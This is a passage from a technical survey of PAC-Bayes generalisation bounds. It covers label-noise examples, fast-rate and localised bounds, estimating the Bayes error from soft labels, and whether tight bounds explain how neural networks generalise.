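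To see how large the KL divergence could be in practice, suppose the prior puts half of its weight on the clean rule and spreads the other half over altered versions of it. We get each altered version by flipping the rule's answer on each possible input independently with probability 0.1. Suppose also that exactly 1,000 training labels are flipped and that no input occurs twice. The table compares three posteriors.

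| Posterior | Training error | True risk | KL divergence (nats) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rule only | 10% | 10% | 0.7 | 11.3% |
| All altered versions, weighted as in the prior | 18% | 18% | 0.7 | 19.7% |
| Only altered versions that fit all the labels | 0% | 18% | 3,251 | 27.8% |

The third posterior has a KL divergence of 3,251 nats, three times the minimum, because each of the 9,000 correct labels adds log(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats and each of the 1,000 flipped labels adds log 10 = 2.3 nats. Fitting the noise lowers the training error from 10% to zero but raises the certificate from 11.3% to 27.8%.

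### Why the Gibbs predictor can err twice as often

The altered versions have a true risk of 18% although their answers match the label probabilities perfectly. On an input with η = 0.9, 90% of them answer 1. The Gibbs predictor is wrong if it answers 1 and the label is 0, or the other way round, and the two events together have probability

η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η).

Its true risk is therefore E[2η(1 − η)]. This is at least the Bayes error R* and at most 2R*(1 − R*), so it can be almost twice R* when R* is small. It reaches the upper bound when every input is equally noisy, as in this example.

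The same formula describes the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example. With enough data, that label is practically a fresh draw from the same probabilities. Tom Cover and Peter Hart showed in the mid-1960s that this rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible one (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*).

A posterior that matches the label probabilities is therefore not the best one for the Gibbs predictor. A posterior concentrated on the Bayes classifier, or on predictors that rarely disagree with it, has a true risk at or near R*. The majority vote can reach R* without this concentration. In all three rows of the table, the vote gives the clean rule's answer on new inputs and is wrong on 10% of them. In the second and third rows, the Gibbs risk is 18%, so the factor-two bound on the vote's risk can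 be no lower than 36%.

### Oracle bounds

Alquier shows that oracle bounds, which compare the learned predictor with the best one in its class, follow from the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound in a few steps.

If we average over samples instead of asking for a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, the bound with λ from the second section loses its log(1/δ) term. For the Gibbs posterior Q*, which minimises the bound, it becomes

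E_S[ R(Q*) ] ≤ E_S[ min over Q of { r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) + 1/(8nλ) } ].

The average of a minimum is never more than the minimum of the averages, so we can move the minimum outside. For any Q that does not depend on the sample, the average of r(Q) is R(Q). Therefore

E_S[ R(Q*) ] ≤ min over Q of { R(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) + 1/(8nλ) }.

With M predictors, a uniform prior and the best λ, the right-hand side is R(g) + √(log M/(2n)). For a million predictors and 10,000 examples, the Gibbs predictor's risk is on average within 2.6 percentage points of the lowest in the class. Alquier also proves a version that holds with probability 1 − δ, but its penalty is twice as large because the proof applies the PAC-Bayes bound in both directions.

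The 2.6 points shrink at a rate of 1/√n as the number of training examples, n, grows. Alquier notes that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, but that faster rates are often possible.

### Fast rates

To do better, we have to look at the difference between the losses of two predictors. In the label-noise example, the training error of the clean rule has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across samples because some samples contain more flipped labels than others. This variation does not make it harder to compare the clean rule with a similar predictor, because flipped labels affect both in the same way wherever they agree, and only the examples on which they disagree affect the comparison.

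The Bernstein condition makes this precise. Let ℓ(f) be the loss of f on a new example. The condition holds with constant K if, for every f in the class,

E[ (ℓ(f) − ℓ(g))² ] ≤ K·( R(f) − R(g) ).

With the 0-1 loss and two classes, the left-hand side is the probability that f and g disagree. The condition therefore requires any predictor that often disagrees with the best one to have a clearly higher risk.

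Here is the theorem in full, for losses between 0 and 1. Suppose that the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, that some g in the class has the lowest true risk, and that the Bernstein condition holds with constant K. Fix a prior P before seeing the data, and let Q* be the Gibbs posterior with λ = max(2K, 1)/n. Then

E_S[ R(Q*) ] − R(g) ≤ 2 · min over Q of { R(Q) − R(g) + max(2K, 1)·KL(Q‖P)/n }.

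The left-hand side is the excess risk over the best predictor in the class. If the prior gives enough weight to predictors close to g, the right-hand side shrinks like 1/n.

The proof follows the one in the second section, but it replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the variance, and applies it to ℓ(g) − ℓ(f). By the condition, the variance of this difference is at most K times the excess risk of f, so it vanishes as f approaches g. With λ as in the theorem, this gives, for each fixed f,

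E_S[ exp( [ ½(R(f) − R(g)) − r(f) + r(g) ]/λ ) ] ≤ 1.

We then average over the prior, change the measure, and use the fact that the Gibbs posterior minimises r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P). The factor 2 in the theorem comes from the ½.

In the second section, a λ proportional to 1/n left a term of 1/8 that did not shrink as n grew. That term came from Hoeffding's inequality and is absent here. Under the Bernstein condition, the posterior can therefore reduce a predictor's weight by the same factor for each training mistake regardless of n, as in Bayes' rule, and the posterior's excess risk still goes to zero as n grows.

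The constant K depends on how noisy the labels are near the decision boundary. Suppose the class contains the Bayes classifier and η always differs from ½ by at least some τ > 0, a condition that Alquier attributes to Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov. Wherever f disagrees with the Bayes classifier, its error probability is at least 2τ higher, so K = 1/(2τ) is enough. This gives K = 1 without label noise (τ = ½) and K = 1.25 when 10% of the labels are flipped (τ = 0.4).

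With a uniform prior over M = 1 million predictors that include the clean rule, and n = 10,000 examples, the theorem limits the average excess risk to 4K·log M/n, or 0.69 percentage points, instead of 2.6. With 100,000 examples, the limit is 0.07 points instead of 0.83.

If η can come arbitrarily close to ½, a weaker condition may still hold, in which the excess risk is raised to the power 1/κ for some κ ≥ 1. The excess risk then shrinks at the rate n^(−κ/(2κ − 1)), which is 1/n for κ = 1 and approaches 1/√n as κ grows. If η is spread evenly around ½, then κ = 2 and the rate is n^(−2/3). Alquier reports that these rates are the best possible in the worst case.

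For losses other than the 0-1 loss, the Bernstein condition may hold regardless of the noise. Alquier shows that it holds whenever the loss is curved enough and does not change too fast, as with the squared error for bounded linear predictions.

The theorem does not improve certificates. K depends on the unknown distribution, so we cannot verify the condition from the sample, and the right-hand side contains the unknown risks R(Q) and R(g). Certifying the risk also requires estimating the noise level, which is harder than comparing two predictors. In the label-noise example, the clean rule's certificate is 11.3%, 1.3 points above its true risk, although its excess risk is zero. Alquier notes that computable 1/n bounds on the excess risk exist for the predictor with the lowest training error, but that the PAC-Bayes case is more complicated.

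### Localised priors

A prior that spreads its weight evenly over a class gives most of it to bad predictors. Catoni's remedy is to use a different prior in the proof, with weights proportional to

P(f)·exp(−β·R(f)).

This localised prior gives more weight to predictors with a low true risk R. Nobody can compute it, because R is unknown, but it does not depend on the sample, so the proof remains valid. The algorithm still uses the original prior P, and the localised prior appears only in the analysis.

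With λ as in the theorem above and β = 1/(4λ), Alquier proves that the average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most

min over Q of { 3·(R(Q) − R(g)) + 4·max(2K, 1)·KL(Q‖localised prior)/n }.

For a finite class, this replaces log M with roughly the logarithm of the number of predictors that are nearly as good as the best. Suppose that in the label-noise example all but ten of the million predictors have a true risk at least 2 points above that of the clean rule. Each of these worse predictors adds at most exp(−20) to the count, and together they add at most 0.002. The bound on the excess risk is 10·log(10)/10,000, or 0.23 points, a third of the 0.69 points from the theorem.

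In a model with d continuous weights, the ordinary theorem typically gives an excess risk of order d·log(n)/n, and localisation removes the log(n) factor. Catoni used these results to answer critics who regarded PAC-Bayes as just another form of union bound. Alquier quotes him as saying that such bounds "could hardly be obtained with the only help of union bounds".

### Can we estimate the Bayes error?

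Oracle bounds compare a predictor with the best in its class. Measuring how far the predictor is from the best possible one requires an estimate of the Bayes error, which a labelled sample cannot provide without assumptions. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that no estimate has a guaranteed rate of convergence unless we restrict the distribution, even with whole-number inputs and two labels.

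A simple construction shows the difficulty. Let the inputs be a trillion equally likely numbers with a clean rule for their labels, and compare two ways of adding noise:

- Every time an input occurs, its label is flipped with probability 10%. The Bayes error is 10%.
- A random 10% of the inputs have had their labels flipped once and for all. Each input now has a fixed label, so the Bayes error is zero.

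A sample can distinguish the two cases only if the same input occurs twice. In a sample of 10,000 examples, the chance of this is about 1 in 20,000. Any estimate computed from the sample will therefore behave the same way in both cases, and in one of them it is off by at least five points at least half the time. The same argument works for larger samples if we make the list of inputs longer.

In the second case, the Bayes error of zero matters little in practice, because no algorithm could learn the flipped labels from 10,000 examples. The Bayes error is the lowest error that someone who knew the distribution could achieve, and a learner with limited data may be unable to reach it.

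Estimates of the Bayes error can still converge, but with no guaranteed rate. Charles Stone proved in 1977, as Devroye and colleagues note, that some learning rules approach the Bayes error for every distribution. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) proves a rate of order n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, by assuming that the probabilities change smoothly with the input. With 10,000 examples, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, so even this guarantee is of little use when the Bayes error is a few percent.

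### Soft labels

More informative labels make the problem much easier. Ishida and colleagues assume that for each of n inputs we know the probability η itself, which they call a soft label. The estimate is then just the average of min(η, 1 − η). With probability at least 1 − δ, it is within

√( log(2/δ) / (8n) )

of the Bayes error. For 10,000 soft labels and δ = 0.05, this is 0.7 points, whatever the distribution. The method needs neither a model nor the inputs, which helps when the inputs are private, such as medical records.

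Nobody knows η exactly, so a common substitute is the share of m people who give an input label 1. Their answers are repeated draws of the label for the same input, which an ordinary sample lacks. In the construction above, these labels would differ in the first case and match in the second.

Averaged labels make the estimate too low on average. With one label per input, the share is always 0 or 1 and the estimate is zero. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the average shortfall is at most

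E[ min( η(1 − η)/(|2η − 1|·m), √(π/(2m)) ) ].

Most of the shortfall therefore comes from inputs with η close to ½. In the label-noise example with 50 labels per input, the shortfall is at most 0.09/(0.8 × 50), or about 0.2 percentage points.

They also give a version that requires only an upper limit on the Bayes error, and a certificate could serve as that limit. They applied it to CIFAR-10 with the classes merged into animals and non-animals, using a Vision Transformer's 0.05% test error as the upper limit. With 10,000 images and about 50 labels per image, the shortfall is at most 0.28 points. The earlier limit on the shortfall, from Ishida and colleagues, was 56 points.

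### When the labels come from a different process

The CIFAR-10 labels in these studies come from CIFAR-10H, for which around 50 people classified each test image. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four ways. In all four cases, the Vision Transformer's test error was lower than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted the test set, but its error was also below the estimate on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. The more likely explanation is that the two sets of labels were collected in different ways. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the pictures, and people only filtered out the mistakes. For CIFAR-10H, people had to choose among ten classes from a 32-by-32-pixel image, so they were less certain. When Ishida's team drew the test labels from the CIFAR-10H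 answers instead, the model's error equalled the estimate or was slightly above it.

For Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, they collected the additional labels themselves. They merged the classes into two groups and again drew the test labels from people's answers. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, and a standard ResNet-18 had an error of 3.85%. By this estimate, a better model could reduce the error by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

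Ushio and colleagues try to correct soft labels that are systematically distorted, as when annotators are too cautious. Calibrating the labels, so that 80% of inputs with a soft label of 0.8 really have label 1, is not enough to recover the Bayes error. Perfectly calibrated soft labels give the error rate of the best predictor that sees only the soft label, which can be far above the Bayes error. For example, if the two classes are equally common and perfectly separable, a soft label of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated but gives an estimate of 50%, although the Bayes error is zero.

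Their solution requires only that the distorted soft labels rank the inputs in the right order and that each input has one ordinary label. They sort the inputs by soft label, find the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels (isotonic calibration), and average the smaller of each probability and its complement. The estimate's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), but the theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it does not yield a numerical interval.

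To test estimators when the true Bayes error is unknown, Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee, which Cedric Renggli and colleagues proposed in 2021. With probability ρ, FeeBee replaces each label with a coin toss, which changes the Bayes error from R* to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)·R*. It then penalises estimates that fall outside the range consistent with this change. On the CIFAR-10 task, the average violation was about 0.3 points for isotonic calibration and 2.4 points for beta calibration, which assumes a particular formula for the distortion. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 0.2 and 8.8.

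Researchers can also estimate the Bayes error of a problem for which nobody has trained a predictor. Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' scores to estimate the Bayes error of predicting whether the machine-learning conference ICLR accepts a paper. Their estimates ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. They assumed that the score determines the probability of acceptance. If the decision also depends on something else in the paper, a predictor that reads the paper could have a lower error than estimated.

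### A certificate and an estimate together

A certificate is an upper limit on the Bayes error, and averaged labels can provide a lower one. Because they make the estimate too low on average, the downward bias does no harm here, and only sampling error remains. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R* ≥ average of min(share, 1 − share) − √( log(1/δ) / (8n) ).

For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.6 points. In the label-noise example, 50 labels per input would give an average of about 10%, so the Bayes error is at least 9.4%. The clean rule's certificate was 11.3%. With probability at least 90%, both limits hold, and no other predictor can have a true risk more than 1.9 points lower than the clean rule's.

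A large gap between the certificate and the estimated Bayes error can mean that the model is poor or that the bound is loose. A test set can distinguish these cases. On MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 1.55% for a Gibbs predictor with a test error of 1.04%. Ishida and colleagues mention a network with a test error of 0.21%. So about half a point of the certificate comes from looseness in the bound, and roughly 0.8 points are errors that a better model avoids.

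If the lower limit exceeds the certificate, at least one of them is wrong. The sample may have been unlucky, or the labels may come from different processes, as CIFAR-10 shows. The two numbers are comparable only if they refer to the same distribution of inputs and labels. Most published certificates for images are for ten classes, whereas the estimates described here are for two. Ushio and colleagues leave the extension to more classes for future work.

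### The irreducible error of language

For the log loss, the equivalent of the Bayes error is the entropy of the true next-token probabilities, p. A model with probabilities q has an expected loss equal to this entropy plus the KL divergence of p from q, so even a model with q = p has an expected loss equal to the entropy. If the next token is equally likely to be either of two tokens, no model can have an expected loss below log 2, or 0.69 nats.

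Finzi and colleagues split the test loss of a language model into

irreducible error + approximation gap + generalisation gap.

The irreducible error is the loss of the true process that generates the text. The approximation gap is the model's training loss minus the irreducible error, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. This split differs from the one at the start of this section, as Finzi and colleagues point out. Their approximation gap includes the effect of imperfect optimisation. It could also be negative for a model that memorises its training data, because it is calculated from the training loss.

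The bound covers only the generalisation gap. In a typical case, it certifies a loss of 3.8 nats per token, including a training loss of about 2. Strictly, the certified loss is an upper limit on the entropy of the next token in the contexts of the training data. The bound does not show how much of the training loss is irreducible.

The usual way to estimate the irreducible error is to extrapolate. For models with N weights trained once on D tokens, the loss closely follows the scaling law

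loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where the constants come from fitting the losses of many models. E is the loss that the formula predicts for unlimited weights and data, so it serves as an estimate of the irreducible error. But nothing guarantees that the same formula holds far beyond the models used for the fit. Finzi and colleagues do draw one conclusion from such trends. The generalisation gap has not yet come to dominate the test loss, and for this to remain true as models grow, it must shrink at least as fast as the approximation gap.

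The randomness of text also affects the bound through the term for the variation of the loss. In the Pythia models, this variation levelled off as the models grew. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation comes from the text, since even a perfect model would have a low loss on predictable tokens and a high loss on surprising ones.

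## Does a tight bound explain why a network generalises?

If a network makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 test images, a test-set bound certifies a true risk of at most about 3.3%, but it does not explain why training produced such a good network. A PAC-Bayes bound could help explain this because it also depends on the KL divergence from a prior. If the prior favours simple networks and the bound is low because the KL divergence is small, then simplicity, as measured by that prior, is a candidate explanation.

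We can test whether a bound explains generalisation by changing something that affects generalisation and checking whether the bound changes in the same way. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) list four such changes: a harder dataset, a larger training set, a different architecture and a different training algorithm. They also want a bound to be non-vacuous, quick to compute and backed by a theorem. A bound that doesn't track the four changes can still be valid.

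### The case for compressibility

Lotfi and colleagues argue that compressibility alone explains much of how neural networks generalise. Real data have structure, so a network with a short description can fit them, and such a network is unlikely to fit many labels by chance.

One experiment measured how the bounds change when the structure in the data is destroyed. It compared a convolutional network, which assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, with a fully connected network, which does not. Each had 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and its risk bound was lower. After the pixels were shuffled, it became much less compressible, and its bound rose above that of the fully connected network, which had never used the pixels' positions. After the labels were shuffled, both bounds were 100%. Building rotational symmetry into a network for rotated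 digits also improved the bounds.

Many researchers think that the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, helps networks generalise. Lotfi and colleagues obtained nearly the same bounds when they computed every step from the full training set, with 11.2% instead of 11.6% on MNIST and 75.3% instead of 74.7% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the noise is not necessary for understanding generalisation. But with a bound of 75%, this comparison could easily miss an effect of one or two points on the test error.

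They do not extend the argument to priors trained on part of the data. Such a bound covers only the step from the trained prior to the posterior, and in their best results that step changed nothing. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also doubt that bounds with trained priors help us understand learning better, and call the approach "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

Even with an untrained prior, a tight bound does not fully explain why a network generalises. Lotfi and colleagues note that their bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better. They also do not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise. And the bound applies to the compressed network, which gets about a third of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong, while the puzzle is why ordinary networks fit almost all of the training images and still do well on new ones.

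### Does the KL divergence do the work?

If simplicity explains generalisation, the KL divergence should contain the information about the problem. Zhang and Louis argue that in the compression bound it does not. They cite the experiment in the section on compression, where the KL divergence stayed flat as the sample grew and the training error dominated the bound. In their view, such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression and does not explain why the original network generalises.

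The flat KL divergence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhang and Louis fixed the number of trained coefficients, at 3,500 or 10,000 for CIFAR-10, which limits how much the file can grow. Lotfi and colleagues instead chose this number for each dataset by minimising the bound. Their best files take about 0.05 bits per training image for MNIST, 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for ImageNet. The architectures differ, but the complexity does rise with the difficulty of the dataset. The objection about the training error still applies.

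Zhang and Louis also examined simpler measures that researchers calculate from the trained weights. A common one is

√( [ ‖w‖²/(4σ²) + log(n/δ) + 10 ] / n ),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to them. It comes from a PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian prior centred at zero. As mentioned above, it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, despite their different difficulty. The labels affect it only through ‖w‖ and σ, which are properties of one particular setting of the weights.

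The choice of optimiser affected the measure more than the share of random labels did. With 10,000 training images and an increasing share of random labels, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 with the Adam optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent at the same learning rate, it stayed between 12 and 13. All of these values are vacuous as bounds on an error rate, so only their trend could be informative.

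In pairs of training runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, the PAC-Bayes measure typically differed by a factor of 1.7. The path norm, which adds up products of squared weights along all paths through the network, differed by a factor of 2.9. However, a variant of the PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight differed by only 9%, so this instability does not affect all weight-based measures equally.

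### The probability that random weights fit the data

The section on the limits of tightness showed that the best PAC-Bayes bound depends only on how the prior spreads its probability over levels of training error. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to show that an untrained network already gives enough probability to good predictors. The marginal-likelihood bound uses this probability directly.

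Take a problem with two labels, and draw the weights of a network at random, as we would before training. Let P(S) be the probability that the resulting network gives the right label to every one of the n training examples. The posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that fit the sample, so its KL divergence from the prior is log(1/P(S)). Its training error is zero, and kl(0‖R) equals −log(1 − R). Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that, if some function in the class labels every input correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, and at least 1 − γ over the draw of f from this posterior,

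−log(1 − R(f)) < [ log(1/P(S)) + log n + log(1/δ) + log(1/γ) ] / (n − 1).

For 10,000 examples and δ = γ = 0.05, the last three terms in the bracket add up to 15 nats. If P(S) is exp(−1,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, the bound on the error rate is 9.7%. There are 2^10,000 ways to label the sample, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the average labelling has a probability of 2^(−10,000). The bound for such a labelling is 50.1%, just above the error rate of random guessing. P(S) has the same role as 2^(−len(f)) in a compression bound, where one bit per example also gives a bound of 50%. The difference is that P(S) includes every setting of the weights that fits the data, whereas a compressed file has to identify one network.

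We can derive why the bound is higher on harder datasets. Suppose the network has fitted the first k labels. The probability that it also fits the next one is one minus the posterior's probability of error on that example. P(S) is the product of these n probabilities, so log(1/P(S))/n is roughly the average of the posterior's error rates at all the smaller sample sizes. On a harder dataset the error rate is higher at each size, so P(S) is smaller and the bound is higher.

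Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that if the average error falls like n^(−α), where n is the number of training examples and α is between 0 and 1, the bound falls at the same rate. Under a further condition on the variance, the bound is about 1/(1 − α) times the error, or twice the error for α = 0.5. Because the bound also depends on the errors at smaller sample sizes, a network that learns slowly at first and then does very well would have a relatively poor bound.

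They tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, merging the classes in each dataset into two. The bound tracked the difficulty of the dataset and the share of corrupted labels, as it later did for the ResNet-50 of Zhang and Louis. As the sample size grew, the bound fell at about the same rate as the test error. On a set of handwritten Japanese characters, it correctly ranked three ways of combining neighbouring features in a convolutional network.

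Zhang and Louis added a test with permuted pixels on MNIST. Applying the same permutation to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, and both the test error (3%) and the bound (14.2%) stayed the same. For a ResNet-50, which relies on the positions of the pixels, the test error rose from about 2% to about 5% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%. Independent random permutations removed the usable pattern. The fully connected network's test error was then about 50%, and its bound was 53.2%. (Ard Louis is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check of the first.)

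### What the calculation leaves out

A probability as small as 10⁻⁴³⁴ can't be measured by drawing random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis treat the network as infinitely wide, a Gaussian-process approximation that Zhang and Louis also use. They estimate how strongly the network's outputs for different inputs are correlated, in most cases from many random initialisations, and then approximate P(S) numerically. They suspect that this last step introduces systematic errors. The theorem is rigorous, but the published values are estimates, so they are not guaranteed to bound the risk.

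The theorem covers a function drawn from the posterior, whereas practitioners train networks with gradient descent. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which gradient descent found functions with roughly the same probabilities as the posterior, but acknowledge that a full guarantee would require analysing the training process.

The approximation leaves out feature learning, which on some datasets affects how fast the error falls as data is added. The bound therefore cannot explain why a finite network beats its infinitely wide counterpart. It also cannot capture the effect of the optimiser or the network's width.

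Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure should react to the optimiser, because the optimiser influences which solution training finds. They agree that it should when the network's predictions change, and object only to measures that change a lot while the predictions and the test error stay practically the same.

Another objection is that the failures come from crude measures, and that newer ones correct for the scale of the weights. They reply that some of the corrected measures also changed direction after small changes to training. They ask researchers who propose a measure to report how it responds to the learning rate, the optimiser and the dataset, and whether it keeps changing after the network has fitted all the training labels.

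The third objection is that the Gaussian process may look stable only because it leaves out things that matter in practice. Zhang and Louis accept that the bound is only a reference point, and suggest repeating the tests where the approximation is poor. If a weight-based measure tracked the error there and the Gaussian process did not, that would count in the measure's favour. They also accept that stability proves little by itself, since the number of weights is perfectly stable but a poor measure of complexity. Better evidence for the marginal-likelihood bound is that it changes with the data.

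### Bayesian model evidence

P(S) is a form of the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, averaged over the model's prior. A model that could fit almost any data has to spread its probability over many possible datasets, so it gives little to the observed one.

Pascal Germain, Francis Bach and colleagues connected the evidence to PAC-Bayes bounds in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016). The second section showed that the smallest possible value of r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) is −λ·log Z. With the log loss and λ = 1/n, Z is the evidence, and the posterior from Bayes' rule reaches this value. The model with the highest evidence therefore also has the lowest sum of training loss and KL divergence per example. Because the log loss is unbounded, turning this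 sum into a guarantee still requires a further assumption.

For a model with d weights that all matter, −log Z is approximately the loss of the best predictor plus (d/2)·log n, where n is the sample size. Statisticians use this approximation in the Bayesian information criterion. It suggests that every extra weight makes generalisation worse, which contradicts experience with large networks.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, replace d/2 with a number that can be much smaller, the real log canonical threshold, written here as ν. It measures how quickly the prior's probability runs out near the best predictors. The share of the prior with an excess risk below ε shrinks roughly like ε^ν. For example, if the excess risk of a model with two weights is (w₁·w₂)², either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero. Then ν is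 1/2, not d/2 = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound on the average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is

(c/n)·[ ν·log n + log(2/δ) + C ],

where c depends on the loss and the temperature, and C does not depend on n.

For a fully connected ReLU network, ν is at most half the number of weights in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the network we train. Suppose that smallest network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, which gives 61 weights including the constant added in each unit. Then ν is at most 30.5 even if we train a network with 1,000 hidden units and 12,001 weights, for which d/2 is about 6,000.

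This helps to explain why extra weights need not hurt, but the result has no practical value as a certificate. It assumes that the true function is exactly a small ReLU network plus noise. With 10,000 examples, outputs between −1 and 1, a noise level of 0.1 and the best temperature, the term with ν is about 3.6, while the squared error cannot exceed 4. Counting all the weights would raise that term to more than 700. C may also depend on the size of the network. In a similar theorem about filling in missing matrix entries, Wang and Yang can bound C only by an expression that grows faster with model size than ν does.

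### Correlations across thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks with different settings and tested how well over 40 measures ranked them by generalisation. A measure scores 1 if it always orders two networks correctly, −1 if it always gets the order wrong, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

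*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.360 and 0.398 for two PAC-Bayes measures that combine the size of the weights with sharpness, the increase in training loss after a change to the weights. These scores mean that the measures ordered about 70% of the pairs of networks correctly. Leaving out the size of the weights hardly changed the result. Measures based only on the size of the weights often moved in the opposite direction to the test error when training settings changed.

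Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Alexandre Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that average performance hides a measure's failures. They also varied the dataset and sample size, and examined each measure's worst case. Some measures that did well on average failed badly under particular changes. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that every PAC-Bayes and sharpness measure in that study failed in a significant number of experiments that varied the network's depth or width.

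Cheng and colleagues suspect that combining sharpness and complexity in one formula discards information, so they measure the two separately, using four versions of each. A network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another should generalise better, and they count how often it does not. With suitable versions, the two together accounted for much of the difference in generalisation between networks across a broad range of datasets, architectures and training methods, though some cases remained unexplained.

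Sharpness worked much better when they measured it with sizeable changes to the weights than with tiny ones. The most reliable complexity measure was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which depends only on the function and not on how the weights represent it. This agrees with Zhang and Louis's conclusion about measures that depend on functions. However, the count leaves out all pairs in which one network is sharper and the other more complex, which are the pairs where a PAC-Bayes bound would have to weigh sharpness against complexity.

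These studies find correlations and do not prove guarantees. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between a quantity that explains generalisation and one that improves it. Penalising large weights during training often lowers the test error, but we can make the weights of a ReLU network much larger by rescaling them, without changing its predictions. Small weights therefore cannot fully explain why the network generalises.

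### Starting from the task

An alternative is to derive the sharpness and the size of the weights from the task itself. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) does this for functions of T bits. The target functions are weighted sums of ω parity functions, each of which depends only on whether the number of ones among D of the bits is even or odd. The paper gives the weights of a small transformer that computes the target exactly.

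They then calculate the sharpness of this transformer and the size of its weights, and put both into a PAC-Bayes bound. With noise of variance σ² on the weights, the sharpness term grows like σ²·ω·D³, plus a correction for larger perturbations. The other term contains the size of the weights divided by σ², so more noise lowers it. The bound applies to any trained transformer that fits the training data perfectly and whose sharpness and weight size, on the relevant measures, are no greater than those of the transformer they wrote down. It therefore connects generalisation to two properties of the task, the number of parity functions and the number of bits in each.

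For T = 20, D = 2 and ω = 10, the bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 examples, but only if the correction is estimated by experiment. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples. Since there are only about a million different strings of 20 bits, that is enough to show the learner each one about 2,000 times.

Training does not guarantee that the condition on sharpness and weights holds, because an algorithm that penalises both could reduce one by increasing the other. In Lintilhac and Shaikh's experiments, the trained transformers were below both limits by a factor of about 100. This supports the condition, but it also shows that the transformer they wrote down is a poor description of the ones that training finds. A trained transformer may compute the function in a different way, with a sharpness that depends differently on D and ω. The bound would still hold if the condition did,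 but it might not correctly explain why the transformer generalises well. Lintilhac and Shaikh suggest checking this by comparing the curvature of the loss around the two solutions, which they leave for future work.
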